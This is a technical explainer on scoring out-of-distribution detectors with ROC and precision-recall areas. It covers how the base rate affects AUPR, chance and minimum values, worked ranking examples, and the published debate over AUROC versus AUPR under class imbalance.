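# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors with precision-recall area: base rates, the positive class and paired tests

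## What do ROC and precision-recall curves measure for an out-of-distribution detector?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same source as that data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). An ordinary classifier cannot decline to answer, so a network that sorts photographs into ten categories will assign one of the ten to an X-ray or a page of text, often with high confidence. A detector that runs beside the classifier can flag such an input before anyone relies on the answer. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis among the fields that need such detectors.

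*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes the problem using two probability distributions over images. The network is trained on samples from one of them. At test time, images come from a mixture of both, and the detector must decide which distribution each image came from. Researchers cannot sample from everything outside the training distribution, so they use a second dataset as a stand-in. For example, they might use the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, as in-distribution (ID) data and a set of pictures of scenes as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Because the experimenter knows which dataset each image came from, scoring a detector is an ordinary two-class classification problem.

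### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input an OOD score, and a higher score means that the input is more likely OOD. The standard simple example comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that sum to one, by dividing the exponential of each number by the sum of all the exponentials. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detector of the same name treats a low MSP as a sign of OOD input, so its OOD score is the MSP with the sign reversed. The method needs no extra training and no OOD data. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still includes it as a baseline.

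MSP is a poor guide to confidence when read as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, the network gave its top class an average probability of 91%. The detector still separated noise from digits fairly well, because most real digits received even higher values. This separation depends only on the order of the scores, as do ROC and precision-recall curves, so any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves both curves unchanged.

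Acting on a score requires choosing a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. With OOD as the positive class, meaning the class the detector is meant to find, each test example then falls into one of four cells.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| OOD example | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| ID example | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

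Three ratios of these counts do most of the work, along with one property of the test set itself:

- Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is TP / (TP + FN), the share of OOD examples that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of ID examples that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged examples that really are OOD.
- The base rate, π, is the share of all test examples that belong to the positive class.

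Recall uses only OOD examples and the false positive rate uses only ID examples, so neither depends on the proportion of each in the test set. Precision combines both kinds in one fraction, so it depends on the base rate.

Accuracy, the share of all examples that the detector labels correctly, is a poor substitute for these curves. If 70% of test examples are ID, a detector that never flags anything is 70% accurate but detects no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel use other measures for this reason, and because any single threshold fixes a trade-off between missed OOD inputs and false alarms that different users would choose differently.

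### The two curves

Both curves use every threshold, so no single one has to be chosen. The threshold starts above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing, and falls until the detector flags everything. Each threshold yields one set of four counts.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal one. A good detector's curve rises steeply and passes close to the upper left corner. The precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal one, and a good detector's curve passes close to the upper right corner. The areas under the two curves are called AUROC and AUPR, and a perfect detector scores 1 on each.

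ROC and precision-recall curves draw on the same information. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a fixed test set, except where recall is zero, each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, with the same counts of true and false positives and negatives. The areas under the two curves can therefore rank detectors differently only because they weight the same successes and mistakes differently.

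### A ranking of ten examples

Suppose a test set has three OOD examples (O) and seven ID examples (I), and a detector ranks them, from highest OOD score to lowest, as O I O I I O I I I I. Lowering the threshold past one example at a time gives the following values.

| Flagged so far | Newest example | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 2 | I | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
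| 3 | O | 2/3 | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| 4 | I | 2/3 | 2/7 | 2/4 |
| 5 | I | 2/3 | 3/7 | 2/5 |
| 6 | O | 3/3 | 3/7 | 3/6 |
| 7 | I | 3/3 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 8 | I | 3/3 | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| 9 | I | 3/3 | 6/7 | 3/9 |
| 10 | I | 3/3 | 7/7 | 3/10 |

On the ROC plot, each O moves the curve up by a third and each I moves it right by a seventh. The area under the curve is made up of seven strips, one for each ID example, each a seventh wide. The first strip has height 1/3, the next two have height 2/3, and the last four have height 1. The total area is (1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 4) / 7 = 17/21, so AUROC is 0.81.

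For the precision-recall curve the usual estimate of the area is average precision. It takes the precision at the rank of each OOD example and averages the results: (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or 0.72. (Other ways of joining the points give slightly different areas, and tied scores need extra care.)

When an OOD example slips one place below an ID example, AUROC falls by the same amount anywhere in the list, but average precision falls much more near the top. The detector has flagged few inputs at that point, so one false alarm makes up a large part of them. Swapping the first two examples, which puts an ID input in the top spot, lowers AUROC by 1/21, or about 0.05, and average precision from 0.72 to 0.56. Swapping the sixth and seventh examples also lowers AUROC by 1/21, but lowers average precision by only about 0.02.

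### AUROC as the chance of ranking a pair correctly

AUROC is most usefully read as the probability that a randomly chosen positive (OOD) example outranks a randomly chosen negative (ID) one. Each strip under the ROC curve belongs to one ID example, and its height is the recall at that point, which is the share of OOD examples that score higher than that ID example. Averaging the heights over all ID examples therefore gives the share of all OOD–ID pairs in which the OOD example scores higher. The ten-example ranking has 3 × 7 = 21 OOD–ID pairs. The top O outranks all seven ID examples, the second outranks six and the third outranks four, so the AUROC is 17/21.

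The same argument works for continuous scores, with an integral in place of the sum. *RatingScaleReduction package* (2017), a description of statistical software, gives the area as the true positive rate averaged over the distribution of the negatives' scores.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this reading familiar to radiologists and credited the result to earlier work by Green and Swets on signal detection. In those experiments, an observer faced two stimuli, one of noise alone and one of noise plus a signal, and had to pick the one with the signal. The area under the ROC curve equals the observer's rate of correct picks. Hanley and McNeil showed the equivalence using a reader's ratings of 58 normal and 51 abnormal CT images on a five-point scale of suspicion. They scored every normal–abnormal pair 1 if the abnormal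 image had the higher rating, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average over all 2,958 pairs was 0.893, exactly the area they got by joining the points of the ROC curve with straight lines.

The proof holds for any shape of the two score distributions, which is useful in OOD detection because OOD scores can have almost any distribution. AUROC also doesn't depend on which class is positive, provided that the scores change sign when the labels are swapped. AUPR does depend on it, so papers often report both AUPR-In, with ID as the positive class, and AUPR-Out, with OOD as the positive class.

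AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. In the ten-example ranking, this means catching all three OOD examples, at a false positive rate of 3/7, or 0.43. Papers also differ on which class is positive for FPR95. *MorphSNN* (2026) counts the ID inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, whereas Liang and colleagues count the OOD inputs that pass as ID when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

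### What an uninformative detector scores

Neither area means much unless we know what a random detector would score. A detector that assigns scores at random flags about the same fraction of OOD examples as of ID examples at any threshold, so recall equals the false positive rate, the ROC curve runs along the diagonal, and AUROC is 0.5. This holds for any ratio of OOD to ID examples.

A random detector flags a random sample of the test set, and about a share π of that sample is OOD. Its precision-recall curve is therefore roughly a flat line at height π, and the area under it is about π. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the level as 0.5 for balanced classes and 0.09 for one positive to ten negatives. The ten-example test set has a π of 0.30. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding smooth cuts between film shots, checked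 the rule by simulation. Over 1,000 rounds of 10,000 random scores, average precision was 0.20 when 20% of the examples were positive and 0.80 when 80% were.

"About π" hides a wrinkle in small test sets. Average precision looks only at the ranks where a positive example sits, and at each of those ranks the positive example counts towards its own precision. If a random ordering happens to put one at the very top, precision there is 1, however rare positives are. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, worked out the exact expectation, with recommender systems in mind. For a full ranking of N examples, m of them positive, their formula reduces to

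(m − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − m)/(N(N − 1)) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

With three positives in ten, this comes to 0.45, well above the base rate of 0.30. The detector's 0.72 is still better than the average for a random ordering, but by a smaller margin than if we compared it with the base rate. With 3,000 positives in 10,000, the formula gives 0.3006, and the second term is negligible. OOD test sets usually contain thousands of images, so π is a safe random baseline for most of them.

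An AUPR is easy to misread on its own because its chance level varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six subjects of Reuters news stories and used two other subjects as OOD data. With OOD as the positive class, MSP reached an AUROC of 92% and an AUPR of 56%. That AUPR is far above the 4.5% they report for a random detector, but it could look mediocre without that comparison. An AUPR can also look better than it is. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, chance AUPR is about 0.5 on comparisons matched by time step and about 0.668 on the raw trajectories, so a score of 0.6 would be above chance on the matched comparisons but below it on the raw trajectories.

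### Pairings, and why benchmarks use many

Every AUROC or AUPR for a detector is measured on one ID dataset and one OOD dataset, and it can change a lot if either is replaced. For MSP on handwritten digits, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 99% against uniform random noise and 85% against notMNIST, a set of letters in assorted typefaces. For a network that tags parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text, they report 61% against weblog text, which they describe as unusually close to the training data.

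Much of the spread comes from how similar the OOD data are to the ID data. Liang and colleagues measured the statistical distance between CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes) and several OOD image sets, and found that detection tended to get harder as the distance shrank. Researchers therefore distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD tasks. Performance also depends on the ID data. With resized TinyImageNet images as the OOD data, MSP on one network design had an AUROC of 94.1% when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% when it was trained on CIFAR-100.

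The margin by which one detector beats another also varies between pairings, as much as the scores do. Liang and colleagues compared their own detector, ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs each image before scoring it, with MSP on 14 pairings, using two network designs for each. On natural images, ODIN's gain in AUROC ranged from 1.1 to 20.9 percentage points. In two of the 28 comparisons, its AUPR-In was slightly lower than that of MSP, although its AUROC was higher. A paper that tested only one pairing could have reported a large gain or a negligible one, depending on which pairing it used.

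Testing on more datasets still leaves some luck in the results. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues point out that a detector's performance can vary considerably within a single dataset, depending on how the experimenter splits the data into training and test sets.

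## How does the ratio of in-distribution to out-of-distribution examples change the area?

AUPR depends on the detector and on the mix of examples in the test set, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose the experimenter collects ten times as many ID examples, and each I in the ten-example ranking O I O I I O I I I I becomes ten I's in a row. Each OOD example still outranks the same share of the ID examples, so AUROC stays at 17/21, or 0.81. But the second OOD example moves from rank 3 to rank 12, and the third from rank 6 to rank 33, so average precision falls from 0.72 to (1 + 2/12 + 3/33) / 3, or 0.42.

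### Precision and the base rate

Take a test set of n examples with OOD as the positive class. It contains πn OOD examples and (1 − π)n ID examples. At a given threshold the detector flags a share TPR (the true positive rate, or recall) of the OOD examples and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of the ID ones. That makes πn·TPR true positives and (1 − π)n·FPR false positives. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and n cancels:

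precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' theorem, since precision is the probability that an example flagged by the detector is positive.

Consider a threshold that catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs.

| Base rate π | ID examples per OOD example | Precision |
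|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1/6 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.15 |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 0.02 |

In the last row, a million inputs would include 1,000 OOD ones. The detector catches 900 of them, but it also flags 49,950 ID inputs, so about one alarm in 56 is correct.

The formula is easier to work with as a ratio of correct alarms to false ones:

correct alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

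The first factor describes the test set and the second describes the detector. Here the second factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so half of the alarms are correct when there are 18 ID examples for every OOD example, and fewer than half when OOD examples are rarer. Rare positives limit the precision of even an excellent detector. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) describes one that catches every positive at a false positive rate of 1%. With one positive for every hundred negatives, half of its alarms are false.

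### Why the ROC curve does not move

Neither TPR nor FPR depends on π, so the ROC curve does not either. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a formula for the whole curve, which in the notation of OOD detection is

TPR = 1 − F_OOD(F_ID⁻¹(1 − FPR)).

Let F_OOD(s) be the share of OOD examples that score s or less, and F_ID(s) the same share for ID examples. FPR is 5% when the threshold is F_ID⁻¹(0.95), the score that 95% of ID examples do not exceed. At that threshold, the detector misses a share F_OOD(F_ID⁻¹(0.95)) of the OOD examples, so TPR is 1 − F_OOD(F_ID⁻¹(0.95)). The ROC curve, and therefore AUROC, depends only on the two score distributions.

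This holds exactly only for the full populations of ID and OOD inputs. On a finite test set, the ROC curve varies somewhat from one sample to the next, as Williams (2020) points out in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. The additional examples must also come from the same sources as the existing ones. Adding a second OOD dataset to a test set changes F_OOD as well as π, so AUROC can change. For MSP on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% with pictures of scenes as the OOD data, 97% with Gaussian noise, and 96% with the two pooled.

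If the score distributions stay fixed, TPR and FPR at each threshold determine the precision-recall curve for any other ratio. Williams checked this on a small artificial problem in which a logistic regression classifier separated points drawn from two-dimensional Gaussians. He measured the curve on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then used the formula to predict the curve for one positive to ten negatives. The prediction agreed well with the curve he measured on 500 positives and 5,000 negatives.

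### Two detectors with the same AUROC

The formula gives precision at one threshold, whereas AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. The shape of the ROC curve affects how much this average depends on π, as two invented detectors show.

- Detector A has FPR = TPR¹⁹. Its scores for OOD inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while its scores for ID inputs crowd towards 0.
- Detector B has 1 − TPR = (1 − FPR)¹⁹. Its scores for ID inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while its scores for OOD inputs crowd towards 1.

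Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. For A, TPR is FPR to the power 1/19, so the area under the curve is 1/(1 + 1/19) = 19/20. For B, the area above the curve is the integral of (1 − FPR)¹⁹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/20, so the area under the curve is also 19/20.

To get AUPR, write t for recall and k for the number of ID examples per OOD example, (1 − π)/π, and integrate precision over t from 0 to 1:

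AUPR of A = ∫ 1 / (1 + k·t¹⁸) dt

AUPR of B = ∫ t / (t + k·(1 − (1 − t)^(1/19))) dt

Numerical integration gives these values.

| Base rate π | Chance AUPR | Detector A | Detector B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 |

Detectors A and B look almost the same on a balanced test set. When one example in a hundred is OOD, A looks good and B looks close to useless, although neither detector has changed.

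The gap comes from the ID examples with the highest scores. When A has detected half of the OOD inputs, it has wrongly flagged about two ID inputs in a million. At the same recall, B has wrongly flagged 3.6% of ID inputs. On a balanced test set, B therefore raises only about seven false alarms for every hundred correct ones. At a base rate of 1/100, there are 99 ID examples for each OOD example, so B raises about seven false alarms for every correct one. Its precision is then 0.12, while A's is still above 0.99.

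A stricter threshold does not help B much. Even at the highest thresholds, an OOD input is at most 19 times as likely as an ID input to score above the threshold. At a base rate of 1/100, B's precision therefore cannot exceed 19/(19 + 99), or about 0.16, at any threshold. Detector A has no such ceiling, because its ratio of TPR to FPR grows without limit as the threshold rises.

B does better at high recall, however. To catch 95% of OOD inputs, B has to flag only 15% of ID inputs, while A has to flag 38%. The two ROC curves are mirror images that cross where TPR is 0.89, and AUROC weights A's advantage on one side of the crossing and B's on the other equally. AUPR gives B's advantage less weight. At a recall of 0.95 and a base rate of 1/100, B has a precision of 0.06 and A has 0.02, so B gains only a few hundredths, and only over the last tenth or so of the recall axis. *Resolving power*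 (2023), a study of how well evaluation measures tell classifiers apart, reports that in general, when two ROC curves cross and AUROC and AUPR rank the classifiers differently, AUPR is higher for the one that does better at low false positive rates.

Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers of the same form as A and B, but with an exponent of 4 instead of 19, so that both had an AUROC of 0.8. They drew 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. At the threshold where B's counterpart detected half of the positives, about 75% of its alarms were correct on the balanced set and about 25% on the imbalanced set, although the ROC point was the same. A's counterpart had the higher AUPR at both ratios.

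The ratio can also change which detector has the higher AUPR. Suppose a third detector, C, gives its highest scores to 30% of OOD inputs, with no ID inputs among them, and scores everything else at random. Its AUROC is only 0.65. Its AUPR is 0.73 at a base rate of 1/2, 0.48 at 1/6 and 0.32 at 1/100, which is lower than B's at the first two base rates and much higher at the third. Brabec and colleagues plot a similar reversal for a pair of classifiers at base rates of 1/10 and 1/1000. They warn that a researcher could choose the ratio at which a favoured method wins, and recommend plotting AUPR against the base rate instead of giving a single value. Researchers disagree about whether a measure for comparing models should depend on the base rate at all, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that in general it should not.

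### The same AUROC in published results

Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 95% for MSP on four pairings with very different base rates. The last two columns of the table give the AUPR that detectors A and B would have at those base rates. All values are percentages.

| ID data | OOD data | Chance AUPR-Out | AUPR-Out of MSP | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | pictures of scenes | 67 | 97 | 98 | 96 |
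| handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 50 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| IMDB film reviews | customer reviews of products | 11 | 60 | 89 | 61 |
| 40 subjects of Reuters news | 12 other subjects | 7.2 | 60 | 87 | 50 |

In all four pairings, a random OOD example outranks a random ID example 95% of the time, though the AUPR-Out column alone might suggest that MSP works on images and struggles with text. The rows differ in more than base rate, since each has its own data and classifier, and ROC curves with equal areas can have different shapes. But the shape is fixed within each of the columns for A and B, and B still drops from 96 to 50, so the base rate alone can produce a fall as large as the one in the MSP column.

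The two scores of 60 are not equivalent either, because OOD examples are rarer in the Reuters test set, which makes 60 harder to reach there. MSP scores about the same as B would on film reviews, but ten points more than B would on Reuters. This suggests that fewer ID examples have very high OOD scores on Reuters.

With ID as the positive class, the score rises instead as the share of OOD examples falls, because the share of ID examples grows. AUPR-In for the four pairings, in the order of the table, is 89, 95, 99 and 100. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, also describes how AUPR-In tends to fall and AUPR-Out to rise when OOD images greatly outnumber ID ones.

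Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled test in *Anomaly Detection*. They used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, on three standard datasets. They kept the normal training data fixed and varied the number of anomalies in the test set from none to all that were available. Average precision rose as they added anomalies, although the extra anomalies were not used in training.

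Researchers commonly split the data at random, which puts some anomalies in the training set, where a method that learns only from normal data cannot use them. Some researchers discard these anomalies, while others move them into the test set. Moving them makes sense when anomalies are scarce, since a larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but it also raises π and therefore the score. Fourure and colleagues found that many papers do not fully describe their split, so readers cannot tell how much of a higher average precision comes from the method rather than the split. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a survey by Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by reporting average precision separately for each share of OOD examples.

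### The lowest possible AUPR

The base rate also sets the minimum AUPR. The worst possible detector ranks every ID example above every OOD example. Its AUROC is 0, because it gets every pair wrong, but its AUPR is greater than 0. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012) worked out the exact value in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*.

The floor exists because a test set has a limited number of ID examples, and the detector can wrongly flag each of them only once. Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A precision of 0.2 means four false positives for every true positive. At a recall of 0.5 the detector has 50 true positives, so it would have to flag all 200 negatives to reach a precision that low. At a recall of 0.6 it would have to flag 240, more than the set contains, so even the worst detector has a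 precision above 0.2 at that recall.

For the general case, put FPR = 1 into the precision formula. At recall r, precision is then πr / (1 − π + πr), and no detector can do worse. The worst detector follows this curve exactly. It has flagged all the ID examples before it reaches the first OOD one, and its precision then climbs from 0 to π as the OOD examples come in. The area under the curve is the minimum AUPR:

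minimum AUPR = ∫ πr / (1 − π + πr) dr = 1 + (1 − π)·ln(1 − π) / π

where the integral runs from r = 0 to r = 1 and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Base rate π | Minimum AUPR | Chance AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

When positives are rare, the minimum AUPR is about half the base rate and makes little difference. On a balanced test set, it is almost a third. At a base rate of 2/3, roughly that of CIFAR-10 paired with scene images, a detector that ranks every negative above every positive still has an AUPR of 0.45.

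Average precision has a slightly different minimum on small test sets because it counts precision only at the ranks of the positives. If three OOD examples are ranked below seven ID ones, average precision is (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 3, or 0.22, while the formula for the minimum area gives 0.17.

Discarding ID examples until the classes balance therefore raises the score of even the worst detector. Going from a base rate of 1/100 to 1/2 raises the minimum AUPR by about 0.3. The increase can be larger for a real model. Boyd and colleagues trained a model on balanced data to predict who advises whom in a university dataset. Its AUPR was 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives for every positive. The minimum AUPR differs by 0.29 between those two ratios, so it accounts for a little over half of the 0.52 difference in the scores.

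## Why report precision-recall area beside ROC area, and is it the better guide when anomalies are rare?

Papers on OOD detection commonly report AUROC and AUPR together. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, trace this practice to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who wanted measures that do not require a threshold. Either area would have met that need, but Hendrycks and Gimpel added AUPR because it takes base rates into account, and they thought AUROC unsuitable when the two classes have very different base rates. They cited a textbook on language processing for the view that AUPR is sometimes more informative. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, cite the same book and call AUPR useful when anomalies are infrequent.

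Precision measures what fraction of a detector's alarms would be correct when anomalies are rare, which follows from its formula. Most of the dispute is about a separate claim, that AUPR is better than AUROC for choosing between detectors when anomalies are rare.

### The case for precision-recall plots

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots mislead readers on imbalanced data because a low false positive rate looks better than it is. In their simulation of two classifiers with equal AUROC, the weaker one produced 160 false alarms on the balanced set and 1,600 on the imbalanced set at the same ROC point. Of the plots they compared, only the precision-recall plot changed with the class ratio. The others were the ROC plot, a version of it that stretches the region of low false positive rates, and cost curves, which show expected cost under different error costs and class proportions.

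They then re-analysed a published comparison of programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce short regulatory RNAs. They ran four of these programs and RNAfold, a general program for predicting how RNA folds, on two test sets. One set had 819 real microRNAs and 11,060 shuffled sequences. The other had 111 known microRNA genes and 13,444 other candidates from a worm's genome.

| Program | AUROC, shuffled set | AUROC, worm set | AUPR, shuffled set | AUPR, worm set |
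|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| Chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.008 |

On the worm set, RNAmicro has the highest AUROC, but MiRFinder has almost twice its AUPR. MiRFinder does better at low false positive rates. When it has found a quarter of the genes, about a quarter of its alarms are correct. A biologist who can test only a few candidates in the lab would do better with MiRFinder.

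Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random on the worm set. That is fair in terms of absolute precision, but RNAmicro's AUPR is still more than six times the chance level. The drop in performance between the two sets also appears in AUROC, which fell by at least 0.22 for four of the five programs. The exception is RNAmicro, whose AUROC rose slightly while its AUPR fell to about a tenth of its earlier value. The base rate fell to about an eighth of its earlier value, which probably accounts for much of the drop in RNAmicro's AUPR.

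Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision-recall plots, which they say are easier to interpret. They found that 22 of 33 genome studies with imbalanced data used ROC analysis and only four used precision-recall analysis. They also call the area under the precision-recall curve effective for comparing several classifiers, citing Davis and Goadrich.

### When the two areas must agree

Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a fixed test set, one detector's ROC curve dominates another's (is nowhere below it) if and only if its precision-recall curve does too. This limits how far the two areas can disagree.

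The proof compares the two detectors at the same recall, where they have the same number of true positives. If one has a lower false positive rate, it has fewer false alarms and so higher precision, and vice versa. This holds for any ratio of ID to OOD examples, so a detector with the dominant ROC curve has at least as high an AUPR at every base rate. AUROC and AUPR can rank two detectors in opposite orders only if their ROC curves cross, as those of detectors A and B do.

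Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One ranking has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPR of 0.514, because it places more than half of the positives near the top. Another has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPR of 0.038. They use the example to show that an algorithm trained to maximise AUROC will not necessarily maximise AUPR, but they do not say which ranking is better.

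Davis and Goadrich prefer precision-recall curves for highly skewed data. They illustrate this with a cancer-detection dataset on which two algorithms have similar-looking ROC curves but clearly different precision-recall curves. This is an argument about what a reader can see in a plot. A curve shows where each detector does well, whereas the area under it averages over the whole curve. They never claim that AUPR should replace AUROC as the single number for comparing models.

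### Which errors count most

McDermott and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out how the two averages differ. Their Theorem 1 writes both areas as averages over the positive examples. With OOD as the positive class, take the score t of each OOD example in turn as the threshold. Let FPR(t) be the false positive rate at that threshold and flagged(t) the share of all test examples that the detector flags. Then

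AUROC = 1 − mean of FPR(t)

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

False alarms make up a share (1 − π)·FPR(t) of the test set. Dividing this by flagged(t) gives the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. Averaging over OOD examples is the same as averaging over levels of recall, because each OOD example raises recall by the same amount.

The ten-example ranking O I O I I O I I I I has OOD examples at ranks 1, 3 and 6. If each counts as flagged at its own threshold, the two formulas use these values.

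| Rank of OOD example | FPR | Share flagged | FPR / share flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1/2 |

The mean of the FPR column is 4/21, so the AUROC is 1 − 4/21 = 0.81. The mean of the fourth column is 0.40, so the average precision is 1 − 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.72. AUROC weights the three false positive rates equally, but AUPR multiplies the one at rank 3 by 1/0.3, twice the factor of 1/0.6 it applies at rank 6.

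Theorem 2 applies this to single mistakes. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as an adjacent pair in which the negative example scores just above the positive one. The ten-example ranking has two mistakes, one at ranks 2 and 3 and the other at ranks 5 and 6. Correcting either one by swapping the pair adds 1/21, or 0.048, to AUROC. Correcting the higher pair adds 0.11 to average precision, while correcting the lower pair adds 0.03. This pattern is general under Theorem 2, with AUROC rising by the same amount whichever mistake is corrected and AUPR rising more for a mistake at a higher score.

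The claim about AUPR needs a condition, at least when AUPR means average precision. Moving an OOD example up from rank r to rank r − 1 raises the precision at that example by its old precision divided by r − 1. Correcting the higher of two mistakes therefore adds more as long as precision at the higher one is at least as high as at the lower one. Precision usually falls down the list, but it can rise if a detector puts many ID examples at the very top. In the ranking I I I I I O O O I O, where I is an ID example and O an OOD example, correcting the mistake at ranks 5 and 6 adds 0.008 to average precision, and correcting the one at ranks 9 and 10 adds 0.011.

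McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on whether errors among the highest scores matter more than errors elsewhere, not on class imbalance. They are right that imbalance isn't the source of AUPR's preference for correcting high-scoring errors, since the ten-example ranking would show it at any ratio. But the base rate affects how strong the preference is, because flagged(t) depends on π. For detector A, AUPR weights the false positive rate at 10% recall about 13 times as heavily as at 95% recall on a balanced test set, and about 380 times as heavily when one example in a hundred is OOD. So when anomalies are rare, AUPR depends mostly on the highest-scoring inputs. Whether that makes it a better guide depends on how those inputs are handled.

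### The dispute since 2024

McDermott and colleagues studied how the belief that AUPR is better than AUROC under class imbalance had spread. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model, added a manual search, and found 424 papers that made this claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The most common source was Davis and Goadrich, which 144 papers cited for the claim.

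Warnings against AUROC under class imbalance are still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls it potentially deceptive when imbalance is severe, because many false positives can still amount to a low false positive rate. This is a good reason to be careful when reading a single AUROC value, but it does not show that choosing by AUROC gives the wrong model, since two detectors compared on the same test set are scored on the same negatives. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, suggests that the abundant normal samples may dominate AUROC, but adding more normal samples from the same source does not change its expected value.

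Several papers from 2024 defend AUROC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) use a simulation and a case study in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* to argue that critics have misinterpreted the difference between ROC and precision-recall plots. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) lists independence from class proportions among AUROC's advantages. The argument has also influenced practice. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* (2024) cites McDermott and colleagues as a reason to focus on AUROC.

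Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), statisticians who work on medical prediction, reviewed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and found no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. They object that AUPR has no clear interpretation, depends on how common the disease is, and takes no direct account of true negatives. In medicine, true negatives are patients who are correctly spared unnecessary treatment. Average precision is literally the mean precision at the ranks of the positives, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on that mean.

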